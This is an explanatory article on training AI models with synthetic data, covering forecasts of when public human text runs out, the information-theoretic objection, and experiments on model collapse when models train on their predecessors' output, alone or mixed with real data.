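# Training AI models on synthetic data: when it helps, when it harms, and whether it can make up for scarce data

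## What synthetic training data is, and the shortage it is meant to relieve

Synthetic data is training material that a model produces. Real data, such as photographs, hospital records and human writing, is recorded from people or the world. Developers use synthetic data mostly because real examples are scarce or expensive, and sometimes because models learn better from a generated version than from the original. Results have ranged from large gains to models that get worse with every round of training, partly because the term "synthetic data" covers several practices with little in common.

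The simplest method is to sample a few billion words from a language model and train the next version of that model on them. The model that writes the data is called the generator, and the model that learns from it is called the student. In this case the two have similar abilities. When the generator is stronger, the practice is usually called distillation. For example, a large model writes thousands of school exercises with solutions, and a small model trains on them. A generator can also rewrite a document that a person wrote. It might turn a rambling web page about bread into a tidy encyclopedia entry with the same facts, so the wording is synthetic but the facts come from a person.

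Simulators and games produce a different kind of data, because fixed rules determine what happens in them. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind built to play chess and Go, learned from games against itself, and the rules of chess decided who had won each one. The oldest method is to alter a real example slightly. A photograph of a cat rotated by ten degrees still shows a cat, so the developer gets a second labelled picture without any extra labelling. Most practitioners call this data augmentation, and it is at the edge of the definition of synthetic data because it involves no learned model. Some alterations make the label wrong, such as turning a handwritten 6 upside down, which makes it look like a 9.

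### Training, tokens, loss and the tail

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it does well on a set of examples. Our World in Data (2026) uses bird photos to explain the size of a training set. If someone learns from 100 different photos, the set has 100 items, however many times they go through it. Each full pass through the set is called an epoch.

For a language model, the examples are tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. In English, a token averages about 0.8 words. During pretraining, the long first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

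The usual measure of how well a model has learned to predict text is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token, averaged over all tokens. The machine-learning author Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model is given "I really like" and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69. A probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. Test loss is the same average on real data that the model did not train on, so that a model cannot score well just by memorising its training text. Perplexity is the number e raised to the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order, and lower is better for both.

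*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives figures of this kind for the company's own models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 37%, 40%, and 47% for the typical next token.

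But an average can hide a lot, especially in the tail, the rare cases in a distribution, such as a bird that hardly anyone has photographed or a disease with forty known patients. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to such a case, and the model's loss on those tokens jumps from 2 to 10, so that it now gives them almost no probability. The average rises by only 0.0008, too little to notice next to the gap of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

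### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024) put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

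The 300 trillion figure is the product of several rough estimates. In their full paper, first posted in 2022 and rewritten for the 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues assume that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, each with 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token is four bytes. Multiplying these out gives about 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that lets each factor vary gives a median of 510 trillion. They judged only 10% to 40% of web text, after the removal of duplicates, to be worth training on. Because a model still learns something from repeated passes over the same text, they also allowed a gain of at most fivefold for repetition. The 300 trillion therefore counts effective tokens, meaning the amount of unique real text that would give the same performance in a single pass. A fifth of 510 trillion, tripled for repetition, is about 300 trillion.

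The largest datasets that developers had disclosed by 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would grow to 300 trillion in a little under four years. The group's own model, which also accounts for limits on computing power, gives a similar date, with a median of 2028.

How developers use their computing power can considerably change the date when the stock runs out. For a given number of operations, the best split between a bigger model and more text is around 20 tokens per parameter, and training at that ratio is called compute-optimal. Each token takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter, so a compute-optimal run of C operations uses √(20C/6) tokens. The 2028 run that uses up the stock would take 5×10²⁸ operations. But many developers prefer to train a smaller model on more text, because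 a smaller model is cheaper to run once it is in service. This is called overtraining, and for the same number of operations, k times as many tokens per parameter means √k times as much text. Fivefold overtraining moves the forecast to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining moves it to 2025. Meta's Llama 3 70B was overtrained about tenfold.

The group's track record is a reason to treat its dates as tentative. In its 2022 version, it predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could outperform collections of books and papers as training data, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. They also found that training on the same text repeatedly did little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Within two years, the group had moved its expected date back by four years.

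### Where the forecast stands in late 2026

The 2026 to 2032 window has now opened, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the stock the companies have used. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Writers still repeat the 2026 to 2032 range unrevised, including the journalist 姚 (2026), who did so in October in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, a Science and Technology Daily (China) article about the market for training data.

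IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4 that much of the recent gain in capabilities had come from better algorithms and not only from more compute. He also said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A total of 10²⁶ operations is one five-hundredth of the compute at which Epoch AI expected the text to run out.

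For 10²⁶ operations, the compute-optimal formula gives about 18 trillion tokens, far below 300 trillion. Hundredfold overtraining at the same budget would need about 180 trillion, which is within Epoch AI's interval for the entire stock. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), mentions in passing that frontier models are overtrained by up to a hundredfold. The same compute figure is therefore compatible with ample text or with almost none to spare, depending on a ratio of tokens to parameters that companies don't disclose. The Anthropic figure also includes post-training, so pretraining used less, while a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

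Progress credited to better algorithms also comes partly from data, because researchers who measure algorithmic progress tend to count better data as part of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, for example, lists the filtering of training data as a software innovation. Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from successive years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and they suspect that data quality matters less for big models. If most of the gain did come from collecting and filtering more of the internet, the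 internet's fixed size matters a great deal. They call it a crucial question whether synthetic data can extend a collection without hurting the model, but they did not test it.

A stall in pretraining would be the obvious symptom of a text shortage, and there is no sign of one at OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted the company's published losses and found a decline of 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable through post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own graded attempts and needs little new human text. However,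 OpenAI measured all these losses on a small sample of its own code, and they do not show what the models trained on. Some of the improvement may well come from synthetic data, although the Stanford report found earlier in the year that synthetic data was still not replacing real data in pretraining.

### Too little text, or too few cases

A hospital that wants to recognise a rare disease has a different problem from a shortage of bulk text. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a country of ten million has about a hundred patients, and better web crawling will not find more. Generating millions of records for the general population doesn't help either, because a generator that reproduces the population faithfully will make only ten cases of the disease in each million. If it generates only cases of the disease, it still has the same hundred real patients to learn from.

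Specialist knowledge is also scarce, and 姚 treats this as the more pressing shortage. Public web pages mostly cover everyday topics and entertainment, with little on medicine, law or precision manufacturing. One of the article's examples is a system at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York that looks for patients with a particular tumour marker, HER-2, to enrol in trials. Specialists supplied the scarce expert judgment by writing eight rules for classifying patient records and refining them against 3,200 real records that experts had labelled by hand. The final model identified the marker's status with 93% accuracy.

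Synthetic text, by contrast, is easy to produce in large volumes. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, which Villalobos and colleagues calculate is 36.5 trillion words a year, or about 45 trillion tokens. They also calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. A few years of model output could match the volume of the whole usable stock of human text, but it might not be useful for training.

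### The objection from information theory

The standard reason for doubt is a theorem, the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let T be the subject someone wants to learn about, D the real data on it, and S the synthetic data. Suppose that the generator makes S from D alone, with no other access to T. Any randomness in the generator has nothing to do with T. Then

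I(T;S) ≤ I(T;D).

The proof takes two lines. Split the information that D and S jointly carry about T in two ways:

I(T;D,S) = I(T;D) + I(T;S|D) = I(T;S) + I(T;D|S).

Once D is known, S adds nothing about T, so I(T;S|D) is zero. The last term, I(T;D|S), cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. The first half of the line also shows that I(T;D,S) equals I(T;D), so a student trained on both the real and the synthetic data has no more information available about T than one trained on the real data alone.

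Suppose a patient has a disease with probability one half, and a test is right 90% of the time. The test result then carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the patient has the disease. If a generator copies the result and makes a mistake one time in ten, the copy matches the truth 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A copy of that copy, made with the same error rate, carries 0.20 bits. This illustrates in a simple way why models that train only on their predecessors' output can deteriorate, which is one of several kinds of damage that people call model collapse.

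Generating more data does not help either. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, and a model fitted to those tosses generates a million more, the generated tosses will be 70% heads to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses 17% of the time, so the real evidence that the coin is biased is weak. A student model that treated the million tosses as real would be very confident that the coin is biased, which ten tosses cannot establish.

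### Three ways around it

The theorem holds whenever its conditions are met, so synthetic data can help only if one of those conditions fails or if the benefit is something mutual information does not measure.

One condition is that the generator works from D alone, and large models almost never do. If the generator has also learned from other data D′, the bound becomes I(T;S) ≤ I(T;D,D′), and this limit can be much higher. A clinic with fifty scans of a rare tumour might use a generator trained on millions of scans of other conditions, and any information it adds beyond the fifty comes from those millions. Distillation works the same way, since the stronger model has learned from text that the student never saw. The student benefits, but somebody had to collect D′ first. This route offers much less to a developer whose model is already the strongest and has trained on all available text.

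Information can also enter after generation, through a verifier, which is a program, rule or person that accepts or rejects each example. This can work even if the generator is wrong most of the time, as long as the verdicts depend on the truth about T and do not merely repeat what was in D. Each yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so many checks may be needed, but a computer can run a program's tests millions of times. The rules of chess were AlphaZero's verifier. The rotated cat is a small example too, because the person who decided that a rotated cat is still a cat added a fact that the photographs did not contain. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic data had shown much promise where outputs are easy to verify, as in mathematics, programming and games, but thought it unclear whether this would carry over to ordinary language, where checking is harder.

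Every mathematical theorem already follows from the axioms, so a checked proof gives no information to a reasoner with unlimited time. It is still useful to a student model, which has limited time, and the objection overlooks this. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract from the data. A large number and the list of its prime factors contain the same information, but anyone who needs the factors would rather have the list. Likewise, a web page may state a fact once, in a subordinate clause, three paragraphs after the name it belongs to. A model that rewrites the page as plain questions and answers adds no information, but the student may still learn more from the new version in one pass. The student gets closer to the limit set by I(T;D), which does not change. Rewriting could therefore stretch a limited supply of text a long way. It would help much less in the clinic,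 because describing fifty patients in ten different ways adds no new patients.

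## Models trained only on their predecessors' output

In 2023 a group of researchers in Britain and Canada asked whether language models lose information when they train on other models' output, as a medical test result does when it is copied repeatedly with errors. The question mattered because developers train new models on text from the web, which was filling up with text written by models. The group tested the most severe version of the problem, in which each model trains only on the output of the model before it and all earlier data are discarded. Researchers now call this set-up replacing.

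Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues posted their results in 2023 as *The Curse of Recursion* and published a revised version in *Nature* in July 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They called the damage "model collapse" and distinguished two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the tail of the real distribution. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually has very little variety.

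### The experiment with Wikipedia text

The group started from OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had already pretrained and released. They fine-tuned it by training it further on a narrower set of texts, a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the tuned model each block, and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. Generation 1 trained on that dataset and wrote the next one, and the chain continued to generation 9. The group ran the chain five times with different random seeds.

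Two features of the design made the experiment milder than it sounds. Every generation started from a pretrained model, because the group wanted to avoid the carbon emissions of repeated pretraining. The 64-token prompts were also real Wikipedia text in every generation, so a generator that made no errors would have reproduced wikitext2 exactly.

The setup was also harsher because the generator used five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the most probable one at the end. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so an unlikely word still appears occasionally, whereas beam search mostly leaves such words out.

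Before fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on Wikipedia text it had not trained on. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered this to 34. According to Shumailov and colleagues, fine-tuning on generated text instead gave results 20 to 28 points worse, which would put perplexity between 54 and 62.

Their published curves do not keep rising, however. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of the research on model collapse, pointed out that perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's 34, or at about 38 to 51. Fine-tuning on real articles had lowered the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by 1.22. The later models lost between a tenth (0.12) and a third (0.41) of that improvement. They were clearly worse than the first model but still predicted Wikipedia much better than the untuned model did.

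In one variant of the experiment, each generation trained for ten epochs instead of five and also received a random 10% of the original articles. Perplexity then rose only slightly. The generated text was full of repeated phrases, so in another variant the group penalised the generator for repeating itself, to rule out repetition as the cause of the damage. This pushed the generator towards less probable continuations. The next model learned from those, and perplexity ended up at double the original level.

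The sample texts look worse than the averages. One prompt was a passage about who designed English church towers in the Perpendicular style. Generation 0, trained on real articles, continued with Perpendicular Revival churches, although it dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. Generation 1 moved on to St Peter's Basilica "in Rome or St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires". Generation 5 listed two dozen languages into which something had been translated, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits by tail colour. The example shows how quickly a chain of models can drift off topic, but it is a single example that the researchers chose, and a perplexity of 50 would be unlikely if the models wrote only text like this.

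The group then used the first model to score every passage the later generations had written. The first model gave a high probability to a growing share of the passages, but a growing minority were ones it would almost never have produced. The tail of real text was shrinking, and a new tail of errors was replacing it. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that only these improbable passages justify the word "collapse" for the Wikipedia experiment, because average performance had levelled off. The disagreement is partly about which of several definitions of collapse to use.

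### How much of the damage came from beam search

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, repeated the experiment with different ways of choosing tokens. They used the same Wikipedia collection and also stopped at generation 9. Their models were GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2, and their passages were longer, with a prompt of 256 real tokens followed by 256 generated ones.

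GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29 to 78 with beam search and to 59 with ordinary sampling. SmolLM2's rose almost sevenfold with beam search, from 13 to 89, but only 10% with ordinary sampling, from 13.4 to 14.8.

Suppose that in real text a certain phrase continues with one word 60% of the time and with another 40% of the time. A generator that always picks the likelier word never writes the other, so the next model learns that the other word never occurs. Drayson and colleagues left such methods out of their later experiments as unrealistic, noting that developers rarely use them for open-ended writing. But even with ordinary sampling, GPT-2's perplexity doubled, and its score on a measure of similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100.

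### How rare events disappear

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the damage to three kinds of error. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. The training procedure may fail to find the best fit. And each dataset is a finite sample, so it never exactly matches the distribution it came from. They treat finite sampling as the main cause, because it would do damage even if every model learned its data perfectly.

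Suppose a dataset has 1,000 entries, and only one mentions a certain event. A model that learns the frequencies perfectly gives the event a probability of 1 in 1,000. When this model writes 1,000 new entries, each one omits the event with probability 0.999, so all of them omit it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model, trained only on those entries, gives the event a probability of zero, and neither it nor any later model in the chain writes about the event.

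If the event does survive, it may still vanish later. It appears exactly once in the new dataset with probability 37%, twice with probability 18%, and three or more times with probability 8%. Each of these copies then goes through the same lottery. Let q_k be the chance that a single copy has no descendants left after k generations. Then

q_{k+1} = e^(q_k − 1), with q_0 = 0.

The chance that the event has disappeared is 37% after one generation, 53% after two, 63% after three and 84% after ten. Averaging over many chains hides this loss. The 16% of chains that still have the event after ten generations contain it about six times per dataset, which keeps its average frequency across all chains at 1 in 1,000. In any one chain, the event is usually either missing or overrepresented.

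An event with C copies in the original dataset disappears only when every copy's descendants have died out, which has a probability of about q_k^C.

| Copies in the original dataset | Lost after 10 generations | Lost after 100 | Lost after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | almost never | 14% | 82% |
| 1,000 | almost never | almost never | 14% |

The table leaves out the size of the dataset because it makes no difference when each new dataset is the same size as the old one. A fact that ten documents mention is as likely to be lost from a collection of a trillion documents as from a collection of a million. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the time a chain takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original data. They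 tested this by training models on wikitext2 that predict each word by counting which words followed the previous few. With a million tokens generated per generation, the number of surviving words matched the theory closely.

### How the average wanders

Finite sampling also affects common things, because small errors in estimating them add up. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each model is given the standard deviation and has to estimate only the mean. The first model uses n = 100 real draws, so its error has a variance of 1/100, or 0.01. The second model uses 100 draws generated by the first. These draws centre on the first model's estimate rather than the true mean, so the second model's error is the first model's error plus a new one. After t generations the error has a variance of t/n.

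After 20 generations, the variance is 0.20, and the typical error has grown from 0.1 to about 0.45. An estimate from five real draws would be just as good. The mean follows a random walk, since no later step pulls it back towards the truth. If each generation instead draws twice as many samples as the last, the generations add variances of 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, and the total never reaches 0.02. Shumailov and colleagues showed that the error stays bounded only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of generations.

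If the models also have to estimate the standard deviation, the spread of the data shrinks. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99% of the original. These losses compound, so after t generations of n draws each, the typical variance is about e^(−t/n) of the original. With 100 draws per generation, that is 37% after 100 generations and less than 0.01% after 1,000.

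The *Nature* article combines the two effects in one theorem. As the number of generations grows, the variance goes to zero with certainty, and the expected distance between the model and the real distribution goes to infinity. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the shrinking variance does not cause the growing distance. For bell curves, the squared distance is the sum of a part from the means and a part from the spreads. The part from the spreads stays finite, so all of the unlimited growth comes from the drifting mean. (They write that the part from the spreads goes to zero. It actually levels off above zero, because a model with no spread still has the wrong spread, but this does not affect their argument.)

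As the variance shrinks, the samples bunch together and the mean moves less with each generation. Suresh and colleagues proved that in every chain the mean settles at a fixed value. Its average distance from the starting value, taken over all chains, still grows without limit, because in a few chains the variance happens to increase for a while and the mean moves very far. A typical chain ends with a model that produces almost the same number every time, and that number is wrong by roughly one original standard deviation.

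The 2023 preprint also shows this kind of outcome in slightly more complicated models. The group fitted a mixture of two bell curves to data with two clusters, then repeatedly refitted it to a thousand of its own samples. By generation 50 it no longer described the two clusters correctly, and by generation 2,000 it had shrunk almost to a point. They did the same with a variational autoencoder, a small network that turns random numbers into images, after training it on handwritten digits. By generation 20 every image looked like a blend of all the digits.

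### How long total collapse takes

In the counting model, the chain must eventually reach a dataset in which every entry is the same, after which it can't change. Geneticists have studied this process for almost a century as the Wright–Fisher model. In their version, a population of fixed size replaces itself in every generation by copying randomly chosen parents, and variants of a gene disappear by chance until only one is left. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) describes the correspondence between the two models, with words in place of gene variants.

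Schaeffer and colleagues used this theory to calculate that the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples per generation, D, times the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For N equally likely outcomes it equals ln N, so they give the time as D × ln N.

This formula cannot be right for large N. Each of the D samples in a late generation copies a sample from the generation before, which copies an earlier one, and so on. Two of these lines of descent meet in the previous generation with probability 1/D. While j separate lines remain, j(j−1)/2 pairs could meet, so the next meeting takes about 2D/(j(j−1)) generations. Adding these times from j = D down to j = 2 gives just under 2D. All the samples therefore usually descend from a single ancestor about 2D generations back, and they must all be the same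 as that ancestor, however many outcomes there were at the start.

The formula D × ln N gives more than 2D when there are eight or more equally likely outcomes, and with a thousand outcomes it is more than three times too high. With only two outcomes it is too low, giving 0.7D when the standard result in genetics is about 1.4D. Total collapse takes on the order of D generations.

The correction makes little practical difference to their argument. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and at that size total collapse would take up to 30 trillion generations. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. That may be true of total collapse, but models start losing rare events in the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect some of the tail to be lost, at a rate that is still unclear.

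Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, worked out when a chain loses its first outcome. In one simulation they started with 100 outcomes, some much rarer than others, and drew a million samples per generation. The first outcome disappeared after about 46 generations on average, while total collapse could take up to two million generations. The first loss came much earlier because of the uneven start. With 10,000 copies of each outcome instead, the theory predicts the first loss at around generation 4,000.

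They also tested the law on a small neural network that learned to predict sequences made of 30 symbols, then repeatedly retrained on 100,000 samples of its own predictions. Across 100 chains, the network lost its first symbol after about 310 retrainings on average, and the spread of loss times closely matched the theory. In such an easy task, sampling noise alone could explain the loss.

### Real networks degrade faster

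Language models have a harder task, and they make fitting errors on top of the sampling noise. In *Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran a chain without the features that had softened the OPT-125m experiment. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of two million simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size from an empty prompt, with ordinary sampling, and they trained the next model from scratch on that collection.

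Perplexity rose through all 40 generations without levelling off, and it rose faster in models with 1 million parameters than in models with 33 million. The researchers also fine-tuned the larger models on real data for tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. Early generations did better than a model given the same training from random parameters, but late generations generally did no better, and on some tasks did worse.

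Sampling noise cannot easily explain this. Each generation trained on 600 million tokens, and a word with a thousand copies has practically no chance of disappearing within 40 generations, according to the table above. Noise removes longer phrases quickly, since most of them occur only once, but a network can write phrases it has never seen.

Wang and colleagues measured the entropy, or variety, of the text each generation wrote. It rose until generation 25, then fell sharply as the models began to repeat fragments such as the single letters "e" and "z". They compare the fall to the loss of gene variants by chance. But resampling alone lowers average entropy from the first generation, so it cannot explain 25 generations of increase. More likely, each model learned its data slightly wrong and gave some probability to nonsense, which the next model learned as if it were real. The autoencoder's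 blurred digits probably have a similar cause, because sampling noise is unlikely to do so much damage in only 20 generations unless the datasets were tiny.

The counting model therefore overstates the loss of phrases, since a network, unlike a table of counts, can recover a phrase that has dropped out of its training data. But it also leaves out the errors that a network adds, which did much more harm in 40 generations of Wang and colleagues' chain than sampling would have done.

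### What the design leaves out

No lab is known to discard all its real data between one model and the next, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice. The leading companies hold large collections of text from before models wrote much of the web, and their datasets have been growing. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. In the bell-curve example, growth on that scale would make the third generation's added error about a tenth of the first's.

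Some developers train models on synthetic data alone. *It's All Training* (2026), for example, presents a fully synthetic recipe for training a language model. But training a student on a generator's output is only one step, and the damage in these experiments built up over many steps with no real data added. A developer who still has the original text can also return to it at any time.

Shumailov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own results, and recommended that developers preserve access to the original data and keep collecting text that models did not write. A small amount of real data, such as the 10% in one of their variants, can help a lot because it can restore information that the synthetic text has lost. Suppose the only mention of an event drops out of the synthetic text. If each generation also receives a new random tenth of the original dataset, the mention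 has a one in ten chance of returning each time, so on average it returns within about ten generations.

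## Real and synthetic data mixed or accumulated

In 2024 a group based mostly at Stanford repeated the collapse experiment, except that each new model trained on the original data plus everything earlier models had generated. Researchers now call this accumulating. The web works more like this than like training that discards earlier data, since new machine-written pages appear next to old human ones and a crawler collects both.

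Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models, each from scratch, on TinyStories, the children's stories that Wang and colleagues also used. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so the "real" data in this experiment are only a stand-in for human text. Each model made one pass through 470 million tokens and then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the group replaced the earlier data with the new collection before training the next model, and in the other they added it to the earlier data.

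| Model | Test loss of the first model | Fourth model, accumulating | Fourth model, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacing the data did the most damage when the generator favoured likely words, as with beam search in the Wikipedia experiment. When the group lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how often a generator picks unlikely words, from 1.0 to 0.3, GPT-2's loss reached 9.85 by the tenth model. Guessing at random among the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's standard vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. With accumulated data, the fourth model's loss was 1.75, almost the same as at a temperature of 1.0.

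The fourth accumulating model had seen four times as much text as the fourth replacing model, which could have explained the gap. The group therefore ran a third chain that discarded the old data but had each model generate enough text to match the accumulated total. In this chain, GPT-2's loss by the fourth model was 2.18, lower than the replacing chain's 2.39 but still well above the first model's 1.82, so keeping the old data did help.

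It is less clear that the models learned anything from the synthetic stories. When the group used only a fifth of the real stories, the first model had a loss of 2.56, and accumulating synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28 by the fourth model. Three passes over the same real stories, with no synthetic data, gave a loss of 1.99. The falling losses in the table may therefore come mostly from longer training, and repeating real text worked better than adding synthetic text.

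The group found the same contrast in a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, where the loss stayed flat over eight generations when data accumulated. But a variational autoencoder trained on 200,000 celebrity photographs slowly got worse even when data accumulated. Its generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories stopped appearing. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had kept the ability to produce them but no longer did so when generating new faces. The average loss can therefore stay fairly stable along a chain while rare features disappear from the generated data.

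### Why the error stays bounded

The bell-curve example from the previous section, in which each model estimates only the mean, explains most of this. Each generation now adds n draws to the pool. The first model's estimate is off by an error ε₁ with variance 1/n. It generates n draws, and their average is the first estimate plus a new error ε₂. The second model averages over both batches, so its estimate moves by only ε₂/2. The third model has three batches, and its estimate moves by ε₃/3. In general, the k-th estimate is

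m_k = m_{k−1} + ε_k/k.

The errors are independent, so their variances add:

Var(m_k) = (1/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. With n = 100, the variance after 20 generations is 0.016, compared with 0.20 when new data replaces old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. A team led by Matteo Marchi found the same 1/k² pattern at about the same time.

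The bound holds even though the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. After 20 generations only 5% of the draws are real. The bound still holds because each synthetic batch centres on an estimate that started from the real draws, and each new batch has less influence than the one before.

Accumulating keeps the error bounded in this example, but the error is still larger than it needs to be. Using only the original 100 real draws would give a variance of 0.010, whereas the accumulating chain ends up as accurate as a model with 61 real draws. The data processing inequality would lead one to expect that the synthetic data would not improve accuracy, and the developer in this example has no reason to add it.

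Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out what happens when the models must estimate the spread as well. With accumulating, the variance of the data no longer shrinks to nothing but settles on average at

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

times its original value. For n = 100 this is 0.984, a loss of 1.6%.

Rare events also survive much longer when data accumulates. In the earlier example, one entry out of 1,000 mentions an event, and replacing the data each generation eliminates the event within ten generations 84% of the time. With accumulation, the original entry stays in the pool for good. The first model generates an average of one mention per 1,000 entries. If it generates none, the second model trains on 2,000 entries with one mention and generates an average of half a mention. If that model also generates none, the average for the third is a third of a mention,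 and so on. The chance that ten generations in a row produce no new mention is e^−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 5%.

All of this assumes that the errors are random and average out to zero. If every model also makes the same systematic mistake, which shifts each batch it generates by an extra amount b, the k-th estimate moves by a further b/k. Because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, the accumulated mistake never stops growing. It reaches 2.6b after 20 generations, far less than the 19b that replacing the data would give, and 6.5b after 1,000. This may be why the autoencoder's loss kept rising slowly, since such models tend to blur every image they generate.

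Kazdan and colleagues tested kernel density estimation, a method that places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. They found that bumps of fixed width spread the data slightly more in every generation, so the loss can grow without limit, though very slowly, even when data accumulate. Narrowing the bumps as data accumulate fixes the problem. In some of these tests, the synthetic points even lowered the loss on real data, apparently because they filled the gaps between the few real ones.

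### A fixed training budget

Accumulating takes more compute with each generation, because the twentieth model trains on twenty times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested keeping all data in the pool but training each model on a random sample of fixed size. They tried this in five settings: bell curves, kernel density estimation, linear regression, pretraining on TinyStories, and fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models to follow instructions. In all five, the loss rose faster than with full accumulating and more slowly than with replacing, and it usually levelled off.

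Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet proved a theorem about this regime, but the error in estimating the mean of a bell curve can be worked out by hand. Each new batch now adds two errors to the pool, one because the generator was trained on only a sample of the pool and the other because it produced a finite number of draws. Both have a weight of 1/k, so the pool's error still settles, at about 1.9/n. A model trained on n draws from that pool adds its own sampling error of about 1/n, for a total of roughly 2.9/n.

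| What each model trains on (n = 100) | Error variance after 20 generations | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The latest model's 100 draws (replacing) | 0.20 | 10 |
| Only the latest model's draws, with 100 more in each generation | 0.036 | 0.075 |
| 100 draws from the whole pool (fixed budget) | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| The whole pool (accumulating) | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| The original 100 real draws | 0.010 | 0.010 |

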